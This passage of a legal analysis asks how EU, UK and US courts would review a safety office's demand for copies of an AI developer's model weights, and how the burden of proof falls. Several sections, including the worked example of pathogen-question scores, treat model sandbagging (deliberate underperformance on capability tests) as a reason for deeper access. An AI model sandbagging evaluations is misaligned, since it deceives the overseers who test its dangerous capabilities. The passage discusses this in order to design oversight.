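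Sharing the copied weights would make the demand even harder to justify as proportionate. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a Dutch electricity company objected to giving the Commission a gas supply contract because the Dutch state, which had an interest in a rival supplier, might see it. The Court of Justice made the company hand over the contract, but held that the Commission had to give the company a chance to go to court before passing the contract to national authorities. A developer could ask for the same protection before the Commission shared its model's weights with a member state.

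The court would also look at how the office reached its decision. In the Meta case, the judges treated the cut from 58 people to three as evidence that the Commission had weighed the company's rights against the needs of the investigation. The office in the example, by contrast, rejected the offer of lesser access, set no date for deleting the copy and did not limit who may use it. Article 41 of the Charter, on good administration, also requires EU institutions to examine every relevant aspect of a case carefully and impartially, which must include a serious offer of lesser access. The example demand would therefore probably fail. A demand for a copy that only a few named officials could use, for 90 days and on an isolated system, would be much more likely to succeed if the office could first show that supervised access was not enough.

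### Stopping the transfer before judgment

A developer has about two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The lawsuit does not suspend the decision, and a judgment can take years. Meta waited almost three years for its judgment. HeidelbergCement won five years after receiving its questionnaire, by which time the Commission had dropped the investigation.

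Annulment is a fairly effective remedy when the Commission has demanded documents, because it then has to remove them from its file and cannot use them as evidence. It would do little for a developer that had already handed over weights, because deleting the copy would not reverse a theft or erase what officials had learned. The developer would therefore need the President of the General Court to suspend the order before the handover.

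The President can act quickly. In Meta's case, he froze the order nine days after the company applied, while he considered a longer suspension. To get a longer suspension, the developer must have at least one argument that does not look unfounded at first sight. It should have one, given the doubts about whether "access" includes a copy. It must also show urgency, meaning that it would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.

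Urgency is much harder to show. The President decided that Meta would not suffer irreparable harm if the Commission saw its confidential business documents, because officials had to keep them secret and competitors would not receive them. He decided otherwise for sensitive personal data, because nobody can undo the effect of reading it. The office would compare weights to the business documents, while the developer would compare them to the personal data because the harm from a theft would be permanent.

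The developer would also have to show that the harm is reasonably likely. If the government's copy had, say, a 3% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of a theft during a lawsuit as long as Meta's would be about 8%. A judge might well consider that too low. The developer would have a stronger case if it could cite a recent breach of the Commission's systems, or if the order let outside experts keep the weights on their own computers.

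If the developer met both conditions, the President would weigh its interest in a suspension against the public interest in carrying out the order at once. The offer of lesser access would be especially useful here, because a suspension could otherwise leave a possibly dangerous model untested for years. The President could suspend the transfer but let officials start testing at the developer's site, just as he devised a special procedure for Meta's most sensitive documents. The office could return to him if the developer obstructed the tests.

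## How would a UK court review a demand for weights?

The EU Charter has not applied in the United Kingdom since the end of 2020, so a developer there would rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Those courts word the necessity question differently from the EU courts, and they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

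### No British law yet compels access for testing

No Act of Parliament gives a public body a specific power to demand an AI model for safety testing, so the AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, who opposes a testing law, told the BBC that no single country could pass an AI law (Constantin, 2026).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to creating such a power. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith thinks the new powers could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre uses, because the developer might count as a critical supplier.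 Even on that reading, a power to inspect and test would not clearly include copying the weights, and it would address cybersecurity, not biological weapons.

The government has also proposed a power over risky suppliers in an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A minister could give a direction only if it was necessary to deal with a national security risk and its requirements were proportionate. The direction would go to the organisation that uses the risky product, not to the supplier, so a minister could make a power company remove an AI model but could not use this power to make the developer hand over the weights. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed giving the AI Security Institute its own powers of inspection and enforcement.

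Any new power would also have to reach developers abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. In *R (KBR) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), fraud investigators had ordered an American engineering company to produce documents it held overseas. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because Parliament had not extended their power to foreign companies' documents abroad. An Act about model weights would need clearer wording to cover weights that a foreign company holds abroad. Even then, a company with no staff or assets in Britain might ignore the order.

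Suppose the example demand is made under an Act that applies to the developer and lets the office demand "access" to a model but does not mention copies.

### When proportionality applies

Under section 6 of the Human Rights Act, a public authority acts unlawfully if it breaches a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice. The developer's best claim is under Article 1 of the Convention's first Protocol, which protects the possessions of companies as well as people. The Convention's idea of a possession is wider than that of English property law, which does not usually cover information. In *Veolia v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2010), where a resident wanted to inspect the council's contract with a waste company, the Court of Appeal held that the company's valuable confidential information was a possession. The secret weights of an unreleased model almost certainly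 would be too, so the developer's property claim is stronger here than under the EU Charter.

A judge would probably treat the order as a control on the use of property rather than a deprivation of it, because the developer keeps its own copy. That makes compensation less likely, but the interference must still be proportionate.

Article 8 is the Convention's counterpart to Article 7 of the Charter. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has the final say on the Convention, has applied Article 8 to business premises and company data. As under the Charter, Article 8 adds little to the property claim when officials want only a file of weights.

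An American developer might be able to rely on these rights too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg court let two people who lived abroad complain about British surveillance of their messages, because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain. The developer could argue that the office interferes with its rights in Britain by running the copy there.

If no Convention right applied, the developer would have only ordinary judicial review, in which the judge would ask whether a reasonable official could have made the order. This is known as the *Wednesbury* test, after a 1947 case. Officials who refused to read the developer's offer might fail it, since they must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. They would usually win if they had read the offer and given a sensible reason for preferring a copy. Judges look harder at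 decisions with serious consequences, but in *Keyu* (2015) the Supreme Court declined to make proportionality the general test in place of rationality.

If an Act of Parliament expressly required developers to deliver a copy of their weights, a judge could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but it would remain in force until Parliament changed it. If the Act required only "access", the judge would have to interpret it in line with Convention rights as far as possible. The developer could then argue that the Act permits a transfer only where supervised access would not be enough.

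### The four questions from *Bank Mellat*

The leading case on proportionality concerns Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury used a counter-terrorism law to stop Britain's financial sector from dealing with the bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The trial judge found that the bank had served two organisations involved in Iran's weapons programmes, but had done so unknowingly and despite conscientious checks (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013).

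In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), Lord Reed set out four questions, which UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces to a Canadian case from 1986:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could officials have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising" the aim?
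4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh what the measure will contribute to the aim?

Lord Reed thought the Treasury should win, but the majority asked almost the same questions and the court ruled for the bank by five votes to four.

The word "unacceptably" in the third question can help a developer. Suppose the office has 1,000 test questions, and 20 of them are too secret to run on the developer's machines. With supervised access, the office could still run the other 980. That might not be effective enough for an EU court, but a British judge would also ask how much the missing 20 matter. The office can probably do without them if they are variations on the other 980, but probably not if they are the only ones about a particularly dangerous pathogen.

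Lord Reed also warned judges not to be too inventive, borrowing US Justice Harry Blackmun's remark that only a very unimaginative judge could fail to come up with something slightly less drastic in almost any case. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in *Quon*, but Lord Reed still asked whether a less drastic measure would do, and left the government some room in answering. A judge following him would give little weight to an elaborate alternative that nobody had proposed to the office. The developer's offer is easier to take seriously because the developer made it before the dispute reached court.

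The Treasury lost mainly because it had not justified singling out Bank Mellat (InsureReinsure, 2013). Other Iranian banks could also have served weapons suppliers without realising it. A developer could make a similar argument if the office demanded its weights but accepted API access from rivals with equally capable models. The office would need a reason specific to that developer, such as a record of obstructing tests or a model that had shown signs of sandbagging.

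The justices also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before the restrictions took effect. The developer in the example has already put its case by making an offer, but it could still complain if the office hid its reasons for wanting a copy.

Part of the government's evidence against Bank Mellat was secret, so the Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, without the bank or its own lawyers. Security-cleared advocates represented the bank's interests. The justices concluded that the secret material had made no difference. An office with classified test questions could ask for a similar hearing. The judge could then look at the 20 sensitive questions and decide whether they were too secret to run at the developer's site. The developer could not see the questions, so it would have to rely on a cleared advocate to challenge the office's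 account.

### How much judges defer to ministers

The Supreme Court gave the government more latitude in a 2025 sanctions case. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ministers froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman with links to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. They also detained a yacht in London owned by the company Dalston Projects. The claimants relied on the rights to property and to private and family life, according to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025).

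In *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court dismissed both challenges. Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations* reports that the justices unanimously confirmed the *Bank Mellat* questions as the right test. They also made clear that a court must assess proportionality for itself. 2 Hare Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers, contrasts this with "a mere rationality review".

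Yet the majority gave ministers a wide margin in judging how best to respond to Russia, as Zybutz (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*. On the third question, the majority found that no gentler measure would have served the purpose. Sanctions are meant to pressure their targets and send a signal to others, and the majority accepted that they often must be severe and open-ended to work. The government could also license some payments, which softened the effect.

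Lord Leggatt, dissenting in Shvidler's case, thought the government had not shown a rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and the aims of the sanctions, so the freeze failed at the second question. He called the decision "Orwellian" and warned against undue deference to the executive, according to REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Ruling Affirms Government’s Sanctions Regime*. Public Law for Everyone compares his dissent to Lord Atkin's in the wartime case *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), in which the other judges let the home secretary detain a man without showing reasonable grounds for suspecting him. Later judges came to accept Lord Atkin's view. They may come to accept Lord Leggatt's too, but for now the majority's approach is the law.

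The office would cite *Shvidler* to argue that national security decisions deserve deference. A judge would probably defer to it on how dangerous a biological attack would be and how secret a test question is. Whether officials can run a particular experiment on the developer's hardware is a more technical question, on which both sides could call experts. A court can assess that evidence more confidently than it can predict how wealthy Russians will react to an asset freeze.

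A milder sanction is usually weaker, because sanctions work by burdening their targets. But a safety test can work without burdening the developer at all. The reasoning that justified severe, open-ended sanctions therefore does little to help the office justify open-ended custody of the weights.

The office could answer with evidence from its own experts. Narayan told Parliament in October that the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. A judge would listen if they identified experiments they could not run at the developer's site. But Narayan also described the institute's evaluations of the latest models as "rigorous", and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Unless the institute used transferred weights for this work, the developer could ask why the same access was not enough for its own model.

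### The Norwegian server

Lexploria's *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013) summarises a Strasbourg court ruling on a dispute much like the one in the example. In March 2004, Norwegian tax officials auditing a company called Bernh Larsen Holding wanted a copy of everything on the server it used. The company gave them access to the server and offered the passwords, but refused to let them copy the whole machine. It rented space on the server, where other firms also kept data. The server's owner, a company called Kver, also refused to allow the copying.

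The companies handed over a backup copy under protest. Officials kept it in a sealed envelope while the tax authority considered the companies' complaint. The Norwegian Supreme Court later upheld the demand, and in 2013 the Strasbourg court found by five votes to two that Norway had not breached Article 8.

The judges in Strasbourg accepted that the demand interfered with the companies' rights to respect for their "home" and "correspondence". But they agreed with the Norwegian courts that tax officials need fairly wide powers early on, when they do not yet know which documents matter. The companies had mixed their data on one server, and officials did not have to trust the companies to identify the relevant files. The judges also considered a tax audit less serious than a search in a criminal investigation.

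Norway had not required officials to get a judge's permission first, so the safeguards around the copy were important. The example demand has few of those safeguards.

| Safeguard in the Norwegian case | Position under the example demand |
|---|---|
| The copy stayed sealed until the tax authority had decided the companies' complaint | The developer has to ask a court to suspend the order |
| The companies' representatives could be present when officials opened the envelope | The office runs the copy on its own systems, without the developer |
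| Officials had to destroy the copy and erase its contents from their computers after the review | The order has no deletion date |
| Officials used the copy for a tax audit and had a duty of confidentiality | The order does not limit which agencies may use the copy or for what |

*Bernh Larsen* is awkward for the developer because the companies lost even though they had offered something close to supervised access. British judges must take Strasbourg rulings into account, although they need not follow every one, and the office would cite this one as proof that an official may choose to take a copy rather than inspect the material on site.

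However, the Norwegian officials wanted a copy because they could not tell in advance which files they needed. The office in the example knows exactly which file it wants and could examine all of it at the developer's site. The tax officials wanted to read the data, whereas anyone with the developer's weights can use them to run the model. A leak of the companies' accounts would have hurt the companies and the people named in them, but theft of a dangerous model's weights could hurt many people besides the developer. These differences should make a judge look for stronger reasons for taking a copy and tighter safeguards around it.

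The judges also disagreed about whether Norwegian law, which let officials require documents and inspect archives, allowed a complete copy. The majority accepted the Norwegian Supreme Court's view that nothing prevented officials from copying the whole server and consulting it in their own offices. The two dissenters challenged that reading. A British judge would face the same question if Parliament had required "access" to a model without mentioning copies.

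### How existing British powers rank forms of access

Parliament has decided in other areas when officials may take more than they strictly need. The clearest example is Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which covers encrypted information that officials have lawfully obtained, or are about to, but cannot read. Under section 49, officials may order someone who has the key to make the information readable, but only if they reasonably believe that the order is necessary and proportionate and that they could not reasonably get the information in readable form without it.

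Section 50 normally lets the recipient hand over the readable version, called plaintext, and keep the key. Under section 51, officials can insist on the key only if they believe there are "special circumstances" in which accepting plaintext would defeat the purpose of the order, in whole or in part. They must also believe that insisting on the key is proportionate, taking into account what other information it would unlock and any harm to the recipient's business. Both considerations would have weighed heavily against taking Lavabit's keys.

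Once officials have a key, section 55 requires them to restrict its use, store it securely and destroy their records of it when they no longer need them. If they fail in these duties and someone suffers a loss, that person can sue. This precedent would be useful to a developer worried about theft. An Act that gave the office a right to copy weights could include the same duties and right to sue, which would make it easier for a court to accept the power as proportionate.

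Weights resemble an encryption key because whoever holds them can do far more with them than the investigation requires, as the Lavabit dispute showed for keys. API answers resemble the plaintext, so by analogy the office should have to show special circumstances before it insists on the weights.

The analogy is weaker in one respect that helps the office, because a model's answers do not reveal everything it can do, whereas plaintext gives investigators all the information they were looking for. An official who suspects sandbagging is like an investigator who cannot tell whether the plaintext is complete. The developer's offer largely solves this problem because it includes supervised access to the weights, for which the closest equivalent is a key that officials may use on the owner's premises but may not remove.

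In other respects, giving up weights is worse than giving up an encryption key. A company can usually replace a compromised key quickly and cheaply, but a developer would need months of expensive training to produce a comparable new model, and the stolen model would still work. A key is also useful only to someone who can get the data it unlocks, while the weights are the valuable product itself.

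The office would point to the words "in whole or in part" in section 51. If the developer's offer left even a few secret questions untested, it would partly defeat the purpose of the order, which would count as a special circumstance. The office would still have to show that taking the weights was proportionate.

Section 2 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is less strict. It applies when public authorities make surveillance decisions, such as whether to issue a warrant to intercept calls or hack a computer. They must "have regard to" whether they could reasonably achieve the same thing by "less intrusive means", and to the public interest in secure telecommunications. Officials who have genuinely considered a milder method may still reject it under this section, though they must also meet the separate requirement of proportionality.

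An intelligence agency might in theory use a hacking warrant under the 2016 Act to copy a developer's weights in secret. A minister would have to find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) would have to approve it. The developer might never find out, so it would have no chance to offer lesser access instead.

Two more recent Acts let regulators study a company's technology while the company keeps it. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an online service to show it remotely, in real time, how the service's algorithms work. Ofcom must use its information powers in a way that is proportionate to its purpose. Under section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can require a company to carry out a particular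 demonstration or test. It can also require the company to change its usual conduct to see the effect, for example by showing some customers a different version of its service.

Remote viewing gives officials a level of access between API access and supervised weight access, depending on what the service shows them. An ordered test is closer to a developer-run experiment. The developer could cite both powers as evidence that Parliament expects regulators to be able to investigate complicated software without taking it away.

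That argument has limits. Ofcom and the competition authority also have general powers to demand information, and either might argue that these cover a copy of an algorithm. Parliament designed the regulators' powers to deal with harmful online content and unfair competition, and it might well accept more intrusive methods to prevent a biological attack. Because their powers have those purposes, neither regulator could properly use them to run the tests in the example.

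### The example demand in a British court

If "access" can include a copy, the office should easily satisfy the first two *Bank Mellat* questions. The parties would mainly dispute whether the developer's offer would unacceptably compromise the tests.

The office's written reasons would matter as much here as in the US and the EU, because the office has to justify the interference. *Bernh Larsen* allows for some administrative convenience, but the Norwegian officials in that case had real difficulty sorting mixed data. A court would give more weight to a credible explanation that some questions were too secret for the developer's machines than to convenience, especially after a closed hearing.

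Even then, the judge could ask why a sealed copy in a government facility would not be enough and why the office needed to keep any copy after the tests.

At the fourth question, the judge would compare the value of the extra tests with the harm from the transfer, including the danger to the public if someone stole the copy. Even if the example demand survived the third question, it would probably fail here, because the office has set no deletion date and no limit on use. An order with the Norwegian safeguards would be much more likely to pass, and *Shvidler* suggests that a judge would then hesitate to overrule the office's view of the security risk.

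Deference helps the government and the word "unacceptably" helps the developer, so it is hard to say whether a developer would do better in Britain than in the EU. It would probably do better in Britain if its offer of lesser access fell slightly short for reasons that outside experts could assess, and worse if the shortfall concerned secrets that only the government could evaluate.

As in the EU, starting a claim does not automatically suspend the order, so the developer would need to ask for a temporary injunction before the deadline for delivering the weights.

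The sealed envelope in *Bernh Larsen* suggests a way to protect both sides while the case is pending. The judge could order the developer to deliver an encrypted copy at once but let it keep the key until the court had decided the case. Officials could meanwhile begin their tests at the developer's site. The office would be sure that the developer could not delete or change the model, and a thief who took the encrypted file could not use it without the key.

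## Who must prove that lesser access is enough, or not enough?

In all three legal systems, the dispute over the example demand depends partly on the factual question of whether the office could learn as much from supervised access as from its own copy of the weights. Often nobody will know, because nobody has tried both. A judge still has to decide, so the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

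Cen and colleagues divide the burden of proof into three duties, which different parties can bear: raising an issue, producing evidence on it and persuading the court. The developer in the example raised the issue by offering supervised access, but that does not settle who must produce evidence about how well a visit would work, or who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be, is a separate matter. In American and British civil cases, a party must usually show that a fact is more likely than not. EU courts have no single formula. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion.

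### Free speech cases

A developer that relies on the First Amendment must show that it applies, as the Supreme Court noted in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984). If the developer succeeds, the burden shifts to the government under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The leading case on strict scrutiny is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Cable companies scrambled sexually explicit channels for people who had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes leaked through. A 1996 law required the companies to block these channels completely or show them only at night, and most companies chose the second option. Another section of the law entitled any household to free blocking on request. Playboy argued that blocking on request would be enough if the companies publicised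 it.

In more than a year, fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for blocking, perhaps because it did not work well, they had not heard of it, or the leaks did not bother them much. The government needed to prove the first explanation, but the trial court found the third equally consistent with the evidence. The Supreme Court called this "at best a draw" and, because "the tie goes to free expression", ruled for Playboy by five votes to four.

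The government also objected that nobody had tried a well-publicised version of the blocking scheme. The justices replied that the government had to prove a plausible alternative would fail, even if it was untested. That requirement would help the developer in the example, because the office rejected the developer's offer without trying it.

In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court required the government to prove that a less restrictive alternative would be less effective than its law. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors, with a defence for sites that checked visitors' ages. The challengers said that filtering software on home computers would restrict less speech. The government replied that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. The Court held that the government had to show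 that filters were less effective than the law, not just that they had flaws, and that the challengers did not have to produce any evidence on the point. The government's case was weakened further because a commission created by the same law had scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness and age checks at 5.5 or 5.9.

To win under this rule, the office would have to compare a visit with a copy, not just list the visit's drawbacks, such as slow hardware or escorts. A copy has drawbacks too, such as the need to rebuild the developer's software.

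The justices in *Ashcroft* also sent the case back for trial partly because the findings about filters were five years old. The Justice Department demanded Google's search records to try to gather newer evidence, but it lost the trial in 2007. Evidence about AI testing goes out of date even faster. An expert report that relied on METR's April 2025 test of o3 to show what outsiders can see would have needed revision by November, when METR could read another OpenAI model's reasoning.

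Under intermediate scrutiny the government still has the burden of proof, but it has less to prove. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for not showing that it had considered methods that worked elsewhere. So if a developer could prove that British officials test similar models without a copy of the weights, an American office would have to explain why it needs one.

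A lighter standard of scrutiny can reverse the result even when the proposed alternative is the same. Texas made pornographic websites check visitors' ages, and challengers again proposed filters instead. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means. A developer could therefore win the argument about who bears the burden and still lose the case because the court applies a lighter standard.

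### Subpoenas and required findings

When an agency asks a court to enforce a subpoena, most of the burden falls on the recipient. The standard authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964), in which tax officials wanted to re-examine a laundry company's records for 1958 and 1959. The usual three-year deadline had passed, so officials could collect more tax only if they found fraud. The agent would not explain why he suspected fraud.

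The tax code banned "unnecessary" examinations, but the majority held that this did not require evidence of fraud. Officials had to show only that they had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to it, that they did not already have the information and that they had followed the correct procedure. The taxpayer then had to prove any abuse, such as an attempt to harass him or press him to settle another dispute. A law that only barred the office from making unnecessary demands for weights might therefore protect a developer very little.

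An agent's sworn statement is normally enough to meet the government's burden. According to The Tax Adviser (2014), the Supreme Court has since held that taxpayers may question the agent only if they point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith. Those facts can be circumstantial, but a bare accusation is not enough. If a developer suspected that the office wanted its weights for intelligence work, the NSA official's remark about wanting access to "all" AI models would be some evidence, but weak evidence unless the developer could connect it to this order.

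*FTC v. Texaco* (1977) shows how hard it is for a subpoena recipient to get milder terms. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how companies estimated and reported gas reserves in southern Louisiana. The trial judge limited its subpoenas to a random sample of 100 of about 220 gas fields and to three years of records. He also let the companies make their documents available where they kept them.

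The D.C. Circuit removed all three limits. It said the recipient must show that a request is unreasonable, which is not easy when the agency has a lawful purpose and the documents are relevant. The Commission considered a study based on samples inadequate, and the judges were reluctant to require one. They also noted that other gas producers had complied without undue effort. The companies did win ten days' notice before the Commission showed confidential papers to most outsiders.

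The developer's offer is close to letting officials inspect documents where a company stores them, so the office would rely heavily on *Texaco*. The precedent is less damaging to the developer than it first appears, because the trial judge had misunderstood the scope of the investigation and the appeal judges thought this had affected the limits he set. They also objected to making the Commission pay all the travel and copying costs, so the developer could improve its offer by paying for the visit.

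An agency can make a demand harder to resist by narrowing it. eDiscovery Law's *FTC v. Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals, Inc* describes a 2012 case in which a drug company objected to searching its backup tapes for the Commission. The judge ordered the search because the Commission had narrowed its request and the company had not shown that the remaining burden was great enough. If the office limited its demand to a copy for 90 days, the developer would likewise have a weaker claim of burden.

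If a statute requires the agency to find that milder measures are not reasonably available, the agency must make that finding before it acts, and the court reviews the record behind it. The company still has to persuade the judge that the decision was unlawful, but it can do so by pointing to gaps in the record. Anthropic did this successfully in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), where Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim".

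### The EU and the UK

EU courts presume that a Commission decision is lawful until someone successfully challenges it, so a developer that objects to a demand must bring the challenge. Under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must still state its reasons, and it must defend them if challenged. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because it suspected him of supporting terrorism. The Court of Justice held that the authorities had to establish that their reasons were well founded, and that Kadi did not have to prove his innocence.

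*Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) applies a similar idea to necessity. The EU published the names of everyone who received farm subsidies and the amounts they received. The Court of Justice found nothing to show that the EU institutions had considered milder ways of informing the public, such as naming only people who received large or frequent payments, and it struck down the rules as they applied to individuals. It upheld them for companies, partly because it considered publication less serious for them. An AI developer could cite the Court's reasoning, but the office would point out that only the individuals won.

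The Commission probably does not have to disprove every possible alternative to demanding the weights. When Italy defended a ban on motorcycles towing trailers, the Court of Justice said that a member state need not prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well (*Commission v Italy*, 2009). That rule concerns national restrictions on trade, but EU judges would probably apply it to the Commission too. A developer offering lesser access should therefore describe its offer in detail from the start, including the hardware, the permitted experiments and the dates.

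British courts also require the government to justify interfering with a Convention right. In *R (Quila) v Home Secretary* (2011), the government had raised the minimum age for marriage visas from 18 to 21 to deter forced marriages. The Supreme Court ruled against the government because it had not shown that the change would prevent enough forced marriages to justify keeping many genuine couples apart.

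Predictions about security are easier for ministers to defend. In *Home Secretary v Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords said that the government should prove specific past acts to the ordinary civil standard, but may act on a possible future danger that it cannot prove to be likely. In a dispute over weights, if the office relied on a claim that the developer had obstructed an earlier test, it would have to prove that claim, but it would not have to prove that an attack was probable. Judges would also give weight to its expertise, as they did to ministers' views in *Shvidler*.

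The table assumes that the developer has already shown that the relevant right applies.

| Type of case | What the government must show | What the developer must show | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strict scrutiny | A plausible alternative would be less effective | That its alternative is plausible | The government |
| US intermediate scrutiny | The measure is not substantially broader than necessary | Little, though evidence that milder measures work elsewhere helps | The government, but it has less to prove |
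| US subpoena enforcement | A lawful purpose, relevance, a need for information it does not have, and correct procedure | An unreasonable burden or an abuse of power | The developer |
| US statute that requires a finding | A written finding with support in the record | A gap or error in the record | Usually the developer, if the agency explained its finding |
| EU Charter | Reasons, and solid evidence that the measure is necessary | A workable alternative, described early and in detail | In principle the Commission, though judges allow it some discretion |
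| UK Human Rights Act | A justification for the interference | Little, though a specific offer helps | The government, after the judge has given weight to its expertise |

### One set of test results, two outcomes

Suppose the office accepts the first half of the developer's offer and spends 30 days testing the model through an API with the safeguards off. It asks 400 questions about dangerous pathogens and 400 equally difficult questions about harmless ones. The model gets 80% of the harmless questions right but only 50% of the dangerous ones. The 30-point gap has a margin of error of about six points, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

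The cause is unclear. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, leaving the model without the knowledge, or the model may be sandbagging. The office fine-tunes the model through the API, and the score on dangerous questions rises to 60%. The cause is still unclear, because the extra training could have uncovered a hidden ability or taught the model something new.

The developer says three weeks of supervised access would reveal the cause. The office says it needs months of experiments on its own copy. Each side calls a good expert, and the judge finds them equally convincing on whether supervised access would work as well as a copy.

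If the office bears the burden, it loses, because evenly balanced evidence does not prove that the visit would be less effective. The judge sets aside the order or limits it to supervised access, and the weights stay with the developer.

If the developer bears the burden, the same evidence and the same judicial opinion of it produce the opposite result. The developer must hand over the copy because it has not proved that the visit would be as effective.

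In practice, the type of case usually affects what question the judge asks as well as who bears the burden. A judge enforcing a subpoena would not normally ask whether a visit would work as well, so the developer could lose even with the better expert. Deference can also decide a case in which the experts are evenly matched. If the judge gives the office's expert slightly more weight because the subject is national security, the office wins even though it bears the burden. Something like this happened in *TikTok v. Garland*, where judges accepted officials' prediction that monitoring would fail.

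The burden of proof also affects how both sides behave before they reach court. An office that expects to bear it has good reason to try the developer's offer of lesser access and record what goes wrong, but it can refuse the offer and wait if the developer expects to bear the burden.

### Each side holds part of the evidence

Neither side in the example can prove its case alone. The developer knows whether it removed dangerous material from the training data, which might explain the 30-point gap without further testing. It also knows which experiments its hardware allows and what its staff could see during a visit. An office that had to prove the developer's offer was not enough would therefore be guessing at what it might find. But the office knows which of its questions are secret and what attacks it fears, so a developer that had to prove its offer was enough would be guessing at the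 tests.

Courts have addressed this difficulty before through *res ipsa loquitur*, which Cen and colleagues mention. The doctrine eases an injured person's duty to produce evidence when the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. A judge could apply the same idea here without changing who must persuade the court. The developer would produce evidence about its training data and the conditions at its site, and the office would identify the tests it could not run there.

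Cen and colleagues also propose a three-part test for requests for access to AI systems. They designed it for people suing AI companies, so it applies to a government only by analogy. The judge first asks whether more access would make a difference. The request fails if the person can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. An office that wanted to prove that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon would therefore fail, because even the developer cannot prove that. The office should ask a narrower question, such as whether the model's low scores come from missing knowledge or from sandbagging.

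In the second part, the judge compares two ratios of the benefit of access to the financial risk to the company, one for the access requested and one for the minimum access needed to establish the claim. The benefit is measured by what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access.

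Suppose the office would have to spend $500 million to build a comparable model, and theft of the weights would cost the developer $10 billion. If a copy adds a 3% chance of theft, the expected loss is $300 million, and the ratio of the $500 million to that loss is about 1.7. If a visit adds a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is $50 million and the ratio is 10. The demand for a copy therefore fails if a visit is enough to answer the question. If only a copy is enough, the copy is itself the minimum, so the demand and the minimum have the same ratio and the demand passes. The calculation cannot settle whether a visit is enough, because the judge needs to know that before starting. It also leaves out the danger to the public if someone steals the weights.

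In the third part, the developer may propose an alternative. The judge accepts it only if it is functionally equivalent for what the requester wants to prove and does not worsen the ratio. Cen and colleagues describe this step as a defence, which suggests that the developer would have to prove equivalence. American subpoena law would also put the burden on the developer, but the comparison here is as strict as the EU's requirement of equal effectiveness.

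### Ways to avoid deciding on a tie

The best remedy is to give access in steps and to decide in advance what would justify each further step. American courts already do this with documents. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employee suing for discrimination wanted emails that her employer could recover only from backup tapes, which were expensive to restore. Before deciding on the rest, the judge ordered the employer to restore a sample of the tapes to see whether they held anything useful.

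A similar order for the example demand might look like this.

| Step | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|
| 30 days of API access with the safeguards off | The office cannot explain a gap in the scores after fine-tuning |
| Three weeks of supervised access, with a list of permitted experiments | The developer blocks a listed experiment for more than two days, or an independent expert confirms that a particular secret test cannot run at the site |
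| A sealed copy in a government facility | A particular test requires retraining that the sealed system does not allow |
| A copy that the office must delete after 90 days | None |

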